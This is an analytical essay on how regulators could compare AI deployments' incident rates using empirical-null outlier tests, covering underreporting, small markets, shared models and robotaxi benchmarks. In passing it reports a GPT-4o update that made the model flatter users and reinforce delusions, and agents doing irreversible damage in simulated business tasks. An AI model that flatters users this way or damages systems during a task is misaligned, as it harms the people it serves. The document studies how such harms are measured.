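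This duty was due to start in August 2026, but the European Union has postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the same dates for incident reporting. The amended provision on dates doesn't mention the reporting article, but a duty that covers only high-risk systems can hardly apply before the rules that classify those systems.

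Developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" already have to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents by November.

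It is still uncertain which incidents developers must report. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, argues that the EU AI Act may not have required OpenAI to file its report. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face reportable, but warns that future incidents may not be. If one developer reports whenever it is in doubt and another reports only when the law clearly requires it, their counts will differ even if their models are equally safe.

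The American laws are narrower. The table follows the May 2026 description by Mengesha and colleagues, updated for the European delay, and adds California's older rules for driverless cars.

| Source | Who reports | What they report | Main obstacle to a comparable rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Serious incidents | The duty has not started |
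| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers of models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | Authorities don't have to combine or publish the reports |
| California's SB 53 | A handful of frontier developers | Catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control | It covers few incidents and requires no public disclosure |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | A handful of frontier developers | Catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control | It covers few incidents and requires no public disclosure |
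| Voluntary disclosure | Companies that choose to | Figures of their own choice | Rivals may publish nothing similar |
| California's driverless-car rules | Companies testing on public roads | Every collision, and miles driven each year | Companies may drive in different conditions |

Only the driverless-car rules supply both a count based on common criteria and a measure of use, so no other source yields a rate that a regulator could fairly compare between providers. The AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release, but it doesn't specify how to analyse the data. Two providers could both comply and still detect very different shares of the harm they cause.

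Mandatory reporting also can't make a provider report incidents it hasn't noticed. The draft European guidance covers when a provider becomes aware of an incident, but a provider that rarely checks its logs will become aware of few.

### Estimating what goes unreported

A regulator could estimate the share of harms that providers report the way the English case-note review did, by looking for harms independently and checking how many the provider had already reported. In the example, that share would be about 72% (0.8 × 0.9) for the vigilant deployment and about 12% (0.3 × 0.4) for the lax one. Dividing the reported counts by these shares gives 800 and 1,800 harms. Dividing those by the corrected exposure of 2 million conversations each gives the true rates of 40 and 90 per 100,000.

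The worst reporters need the largest audits. If auditors find n harms and the provider had reported a share p of them, the relative standard error of p is about

u = √((1 − p) / (n·p))

To reduce this error to 10%, auditors would need to find about 40 harms at the vigilant deployment and more than 700 at the lax one. Adding u² to τ² in the null allows for the remaining error. With u at 0.1 and τ at 0.3, this raises the limit for a very large deployment only from 1.49 to 1.52. The limit would be 1.82 if nobody measured the differences in reporting.

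The calibrated scores can help a regulator decide which deployments to audit. The lax deployment's score is −2.4, lower than the scores of about 99% of ordinary deployments. A test for excess harm does not flag such a low score, but a regulator could treat it as a reason to check for missing reports. Some deployments will have low scores because they are safe, so a low score is not enough to accuse anyone of underreporting.

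The harms that auditors find most easily are probably also the ones that providers are most likely to report, so audits would make reporting look more complete than it is. Harms that happen after a user closes the app may not appear in the logs. To count them, a regulator would need other sources, such as hospital records or user surveys, and would have to link each record or response to the right deployment.

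## Few developers, shared models and rare harms

Even with complete incident counts and fair expected counts, the smoothed null would still depend on the market it is fitted to, because the units' own scores determine what counts as ordinary. This works if there are many units, their central scores follow a normal curve, they fail more or less independently, and most of them are sound. Dialysis facilities nearly meet these conditions, but AI deployments meet only some of them, and AI developers don't come close.

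### How many units the null needs

Xia and colleagues had thousands of facilities and found 50 to 300 per size group satisfactory. They warned that an analyst with far fewer should allow for uncertainty in the null itself. There are far fewer than 50 frontier AI developers, and over 80% of deployments depend on three of them, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on AI insurance by Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026). Deployments are far more numerous than developers. Trout and colleagues put the number of AI agents in the millions, although one deployment may run many of them.

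The table shows how precisely τ, the standard deviation of the true ratios, can be estimated from different numbers of units. It assumes that the units are very large, that their true ratios are normally distributed, and that the estimate of τ is 0.3.

| Units | 95% interval for τ | Resulting limit on the incident ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.21 to 0.55 | 1.34 to 1.90 |
| 15 | 0.22 to 0.47 | 1.36 to 1.78 |
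| 50 | 0.25 to 0.37 | 1.41 to 1.61 |
| 200 | 0.27 to 0.33 | 1.45 to 1.55 |

With ten developers, a ratio of 1.6 could be well within the ordinary range or far outside it. These intervals are also too narrow for an empirical null, because they use every unit's score. An empirical null fitted to the central 80% of scores, with the share of ordinary units also unknown, can need about 12 times as many units for the same precision. Estimates from 200 units would then be about as precise as those from the 15 in the table. This loss of precision was acceptable in the dialysis analysis because its straight line combined the estimates from many size groups.

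In a very small market, it can be impossible to flag any developer. If an analyst calculates the mean and standard deviation from n developers, none of them can be more than (n − 1)/√n standard deviations above the mean. With four developers, the maximum is 1.5, which is below the threshold of 1.645, so a 5% test could not flag a developer however dangerous its models were. A 0.2% test could not flag any developer in a market of ten.

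Comparing each developer only with the others removes this ceiling but makes the limit very high. With three others to estimate the spread from, a developer has to be about 3.4 standard deviations above their average to be flagged. If the estimated standard deviation is 0.3, its incident rate has to be about twice theirs.

A small sample can also reduce the estimated spread to zero. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) ran AI agents repeatedly on simulated business tasks and counted the runs in which they did irreversible damage. Across 13 model-task pairs that produced damage, the damage rates varied less than chance alone would predict. The estimated variance between pairs was negative, so the estimator set it to zero. Khurdi warns that this does not prove the pairs were alike. A regulator who got the same result for 13 developers and treated the variance as truly zero would again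 be testing each developer against the average.

### How many outliers the null can tolerate

Having many units does not make a fitted null reliable if too many of them are outliers. In *False discovery rate control with unknown null distribution*, Roquain and Verzelen (2019) studied when a fitted null can do as well as the true one. In their model, more than half of n units follow one normal distribution with an unknown mean and variance, while up to k others can follow any distributions. The goal is to control the share of flags that are false and to find as many real outliers as someone who knew the true null would.

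Roquain and Verzelen proved that a procedure can achieve both if the number of outliers, k, is much smaller than n/log(n), where n is the number of units, and that no procedure can if k is much larger. For 1,000 units, n/log(n) is about 145. The theorem describes only how the tolerable number of outliers grows with n, so 145 is not an exact cutoff. They advise against applying these methods blindly when around 10% of the units are outliers.

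The proof uses pairs of markets that produce the same data but have different nulls. In one invented market, all deployments are ordinary and τ is 0.3. In another, 80% are ordinary, with a τ of 0.24, and the other 20% are unusually dangerous or unusually safe, in proportions that make the overall histogram match the first market's. The correct limit for a very large deployment is 1.49 in the first market and 1.39 in the second, but a regulator cannot tell which market it is regulating, however much incident data it collects.

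Xia's fitting method assumes the first reading, because it treats every unit in the central interval as ordinary. Kotekal and Gao (2024) give a more encouraging later result in *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference*. They assume that an outlier has the same random variation as an ordinary unit, plus a shift of its own, and show that an analyst can then estimate the spread ever more accurately as n grows, provided that fewer than half the units are outliers. Estimating the mean as well requires ordinary units to outnumber outliers by a margin that is large compared with √n.

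This assumption rules out the second market above, in which the outliers leave a gap exactly at the average. It is also fairly plausible for AI, since dangerous deployments have an unrecorded case mix, as other deployments do. However, Kotekal and Gao prove their result for a different estimator, so it does not guarantee that Xia's method will work with many outliers.

Small errors in the null matter more when the threshold is strict. If the estimated standard deviation is 10% too low, a test meant to flag 0.2% of ordinary units flags nearly 0.5% of them. Roquain and Verzelen suggest calculating a range of nulls that fit the data and checking whether the flags change across that range. If using any null in that range would produce no flags, they advise flagging nothing.

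### Rare harms and the shape of the null

The null is a normal curve, and whether it fits depends on the scale of measurement. *Choosing an Appropriate Outlier‐Detection Method When Comparing Institutional Performances in Clinical Audits* (Sui, Ambler and colleagues, October 2026) compared two standard methods. A funnel plot with the multiplicative correction assumes that units' event rates are normally distributed, while a logistic random-effects model assumes that the log odds are. The two assumptions nearly agree when about half of patients have the event, but not when the event is rare.

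The simulated data had 100 units with 1,000 patients each. Either 4% or 8% of the units were outliers, and the generated rates suited the funnel plot. For the 4% case, the table gives the share of true outliers that both methods classified the same way.

| Overdispersion factor | 2% of patients have the event | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 83% | 98% |
| 4 | 48% | 67% | 99% |
| 8 | 2% | 52% | 99% |

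The figure is 2% because, in that scenario, a unit 2.3 standard deviations better than average would have had a negative event rate, so the simulation gave it no events. On the rate scale, zero is only 1.6 standard deviations below the average, too close for the funnel plot to flag. On the logarithmic scale, zero is extreme. The logistic model therefore tends to flag the good outliers and miss the bad ones, while the funnel plot does the opposite.

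An overdispersion factor of 8 is high. With 20 expected events per unit, it corresponds to a τ of about 0.6. The τ of 0.3 used for the invented deployments gives a factor of about 2.8. At that level the methods would agree on roughly half of the outliers, which is still a poor basis for a public label.

Sui and colleagues found a milder disagreement in real data on deaths within 30 days of a procedure to open narrowed heart arteries, where average mortality was 3.4%. Among 88 UK hospitals, the funnel plot flagged two as worse than expected, and the logistic model flagged only one of those two. The funnel plot flagged two hospitals as better than expected, and the logistic model flagged six. Checks of the scores' shape favoured the funnel plot here, and the same checks worked well in simulation. When the simulated data suited the funnel plot, the checks selected it at least 86% of the time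 if 2% of patients had the event, but as little as 68% of the time if 10% did.

Harmful AI outputs are much rarer than these deaths. The misbehaviour that OpenAI measured in its replay study occurred in between about one and several hundred of every 100,000 replies. Rates that low can rise much further than they can fall, so the true ratios are probably skewed. If they are, the smoothed null, which relies on the same kind of assumption as the funnel plot, would flag too many ordinary deployments as harmful.

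The tails may also be too heavy for a normal curve. *Conformalized Multiple Testing under Unknown Null Distribution with Symmetric Errors* (2025) gives unobserved covariates as a common cause of heavy tails, and in provider profiling the empirical null is supposed to absorb the effects of those covariates. Suppose the true ratios follow a t-distribution with five degrees of freedom, a standard heavy-tailed curve, and the fitted normal curve matches its central 80%. A 5% test would then flag about 6% of ordinary deployments, which hardly matters. A 0.2% test would flag about 1%, five times the intended rate. This is a problem for a regulator that uses a strict threshold to protect providers from false public labels.

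### Zero counts and single disasters

Most deployments will have no incidents of the most serious harms. If a harm occurs once per million conversations, a deployment of A's size, with 130,000 conversations, would have 0.13 incidents on average. By Xia's formula, it scores −0.15 if it has none, 1.52 if it has one and 2.65 if it has two. Among 1,000 such deployments, about 878 would have no incidents and therefore the same score.

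The central 80% of the scores in that distribution are identical, so an analyst cannot fit a normal curve to them. This is a good reason for the dialysis study's minimum of three expected deaths. Under the same rule, a deployment would need 3 million conversations before a regulator could include it in the comparison.

A clean record is weak evidence of a low incident rate at this size. A deployment with no incidents in N conversations could still have a true rate as high as about 3/N, by the usual 95% bound. For 130,000 conversations, that is 23 per million, or 23 times the average. Khurdi found the same problem in tests of agents. In the main development set, a single run missed 80% of the pairs of models and tasks that could cause damage. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model tested, caused damage on one task in 16% of runs, so an auditor would need 18 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing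 it at least once.

When a harm is rare, a single incident can be enough to flag a deployment. Suppose the expected number of disasters of some kind is 0.01 per deployment. One disaster then gives a Z-score of 2.6, which is enough for a flag at the 5% level but not at the 0.2% level, where the cutoff is 2.9. Among 1,000 equally safe deployments, about ten would have a disaster by chance, so this score alone doesn't show that a deployment is less safe than the others. Even so, a regulator shouldn't ignore a disaster because its score is below the cutoff.

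The count also depends on how the regulator divides an event. If an agent deletes the records of 10,000 customers because of one bug, the regulator could count one incident or 10,000. Counting each customer breaks the Poisson assumption, since the losses did not happen independently. If incidents typically arrive in batches of ten, chance alone gives Z a variance of about 10 instead of 1. The fitted line can account for this when batches are similar across the market, but not when one deployment has a very large batch.

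Regulators should investigate such events individually. Insurers of nuclear power stations had very little accident data, but Trout and colleagues report that by the 1970s these insurers were rating nuclear incidents with remarkable accuracy, partly because of extensive on-site inspections and dedicated engineering staff. An AI regulator could likewise learn more about a deployment's risk of disaster from its safeguards than from its count of zero incidents.

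### Deployments that share a model

A thousand deployments may provide much less information than a thousand dialysis facilities, because many of them run on the same few models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a fault in one model can spread to every application that depends on it. In 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o more flattering, then reversed it about a week later after many users found that it would, for example, reinforce people's delusions. Any deployment using the updated model could have become worse at the same time, without its operator changing anything.

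Trout and colleagues mention two reasons why shared failures may be less widespread than the concentration suggests. Each developer offers several families of models that fail in different ways, and most application developers keep a backup model from another company. The backups protect against outages more than against subtle harms, because an operator has to notice a problem before switching. They also make incidents harder to count, since a deployment that switches models during the year has incidents from both. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) adds that changing vendors may not help if both use the same underlying model, but that the same error can affect the model's users differently.

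In an invented example, 300 of 1,000 very large deployments use the same model, and an update introduces a flaw that raises their incident rates by 50%. The market average rises by 15%, so the affected deployments now have an average ratio of 1.30 and the others 0.87. If τ was 0.3 before the update, the standard deviation across the whole market rises to about 0.37. Counting all of this spread as ordinary raises the null's limit from 1.49 to 1.60.

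That limit flags only about 67 of the 300 affected deployments. Most of those 67 had high incident rates to begin with, perhaps because of their users. The regulator would see 67 apparently separate problems at 67 companies and would miss the other 233 deployments, which have the same flaw.

What a flag can reveal depends on which units the regulator compares.

| Units compared | What the null treats as ordinary | What the comparison can miss |
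|---|---|---|
| Deployments of one model | Differences in users, filters and settings | Any flaw in the model itself |
| All deployments | The same differences, plus differences between models | Most deployments of a moderately flawed model |
| Organisations that deploy AI | Differences between organisations | One dangerous product among many safe ones |
| Developers | Differences between developers | Almost anything, if there are only a few developers |

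The third row results from averaging. If a company has ten deployments of equal size, one with a ratio of 3 and nine with a ratio of 1, the company's ratio is only 1.2.

A regulator can recover much of the lost information by recording which model each deployment uses and comparing the models' averages. In the example, the average for the 300 affected deployments has a standard error of about 0.02, so a gap between 1.30 and 0.87 could not be due to chance. The gap could still come from differences in the models' users, which a replay could test. With only three developers, the regulator could say that the gap exists and that it widened after the update, but not whether a gap of that size was unusual.

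### Failures across developers

Models from different developers also tend to make the same mistakes. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested 15 models from five families on true and false claims, using probes that read the models' internal states. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. Pairing a model with one from another family, rather than its own, barely changed how often both accepted the same false claim.

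In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 across 568 questions. Part of this correlation probably comes from the questions, since a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more on wrong answers. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports that in simulated financial markets, capable models from different companies failed together more than weak models from the same company did.

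These studies all measured mistakes on set tasks rather than incidents among users, so they do not show how strongly incident rates are correlated across developers. But they make it unsafe to assume that developers fail independently, and the dependence may grow as models improve.

Kotekal and Gao describe what a cause shared by every unit does to a null. If the Z-scores all have correlation ρ with one another, each can be written as

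Z = √ρ · W + √(1 − ρ) · ε

where W is the same for every unit and ε is each unit's own chance variation. In any one year, W has a single value. It moves the whole histogram to the left or right by √ρ·W, and the spread around the new centre has a variance of 1 − ρ instead of 1. An empirical null follows the histogram. Roquain and Verzelen found in simulations that this makes fitted nulls work well under equal correlation, because they remove the shared part and leave less noise. This is an advantage for someone searching for unusual genes. For a regulator, W could be a harm that every AI system has in common.

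### When every deployment gets worse

Suppose every deployment's harm rate triples in a year. The observed counts triple, and so do the expected counts, because they come from the market average. The next table shows the effect on the four invented deployments, with τ still at 0.3.

| Deployment | Incidents before | Incidents after | Z-score and cut-off before | Z-score and cut-off after | Flag before and after? |
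|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33 | 99 | 1.6 (3.0) | 2.8 (4.6) | No |
| B | 520 | 1,560 | 6.0 (10.0) | 10.4 (17.2) | No |
| C | 640 | 1,920 | 12.0 (10.0) | 20.8 (17.2) | Yes |
| D | 480 | 1,440 | 4.0 (10.0) | 6.9 (17.2) | No |

The 3,346 additional incidents produce no new flags because every incident ratio stays the same. A small deployment very close to its limit could gain a flag because more incidents provide more evidence about it, but that flag would not indicate that harm had risen. The test against the average would also miss the rise.

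The increase doesn't have to affect every deployment. If the harm rate triples at 60% of deployments, those deployments have an average ratio of only 1.36, while the unaffected ones have 0.45. Because the affected majority makes up the central bulk of the scores, it would look ordinary under the null, and the unaffected minority would look unusually good.

A regulator could detect the increase by keeping last year's rates as the baseline. The four ratios would then be between 3.6 and 4.8, far above every limit. This works only if detection and reporting have not changed, and it means accepting last year's level of harm as tolerable. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) also raises the possibility that a group of agents exceeds an institution's tolerance for harm even though each agent looks acceptable in isolation. Someone has to set a limit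 on the group's total harm to detect that.

### Robotaxis and human drivers

Driverless cars have an external standard that most AI lacks, because people already drive on the same streets and the police record many of their crashes. On its safety page, Waymo compares its cars with the average human crash rate over the same distance in the same areas, regardless of fault. By June 2026, the cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes the company's figure of 841 fewer crashes with injuries. The 82% reduction and the 841 fewer crashes imply about 1,026 expected crashes and 185 observed, an incident ratio of 0.18.

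Comparison with human drivers needs only one company, so it doesn't depend on a spread between providers, a majority of sound providers or size groups. If every robotaxi company's injury rate tripled, comparing the companies with each other would not reveal the increase, but Waymo's ratio to human drivers would rise from 0.18 to 0.54.

Independent researchers reached a similar conclusion with narrower data. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), compared about 50 million driverless miles with 222 billion human miles in the same places. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 68% lower than the human rate, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The result varied by city, from 76% lower in Phoenix to 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. There were only 64 driverless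 crashes in total, so the figures for single cities are much less certain than the overall one.

Even here, the right standard is hard to define. Companies have to report minor bumps that a human driver would never mention to the police. AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* reports that IIHS judged only 22% of an initial 736 crashes likely to be police-reportable. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that San Francisco's smaller gap may reflect inconsistencies in that criterion. Many human crashes also never reach a police report. According to the trade newsletter EVwire, Waymo adjusts its injury benchmark for this underreporting, so the result depends partly on a model.

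An external standard also needs risk adjustment for case mix, just as a market average does. Auto Service World reports that Waymo's cars operated in tightly defined areas and did not use freeways during the IIHS study, so the researchers excluded freeways from the comparison. In 31 of the 64 driverless crashes, nobody was in the Waymo, so there were fewer people to injure.

Someone then has to decide whether matching human drivers is good enough. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and Streetsblog's headline called the human standard far too low. At 0.18 times the human average, Waymo's injury rate could rise fivefold and still be below that average. If regulators made Waymo's own record the standard instead, they would label a rival that halved the human injury rate as unusually harmful, because its rate would be 2.8 times the permitted one.

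Most other AI systems have no equivalent of the police record. Nobody counts harmful advice per conversation from doctors, teachers or friends, and the people who confide in a chatbot may have had no one else to ask. Comparing the chatbot with professional help would then hold it to a standard of care those users were never going to receive, while comparing it with no help at all could make a good deal of careless advice seem acceptable. A coding agent that works through thousands of accounts overnight has no human counterpart whose error rate a regulator could use. For these systems, an authority would have to set a tolerable rate for each type of harm directly and defend it to the people who bear the risk.
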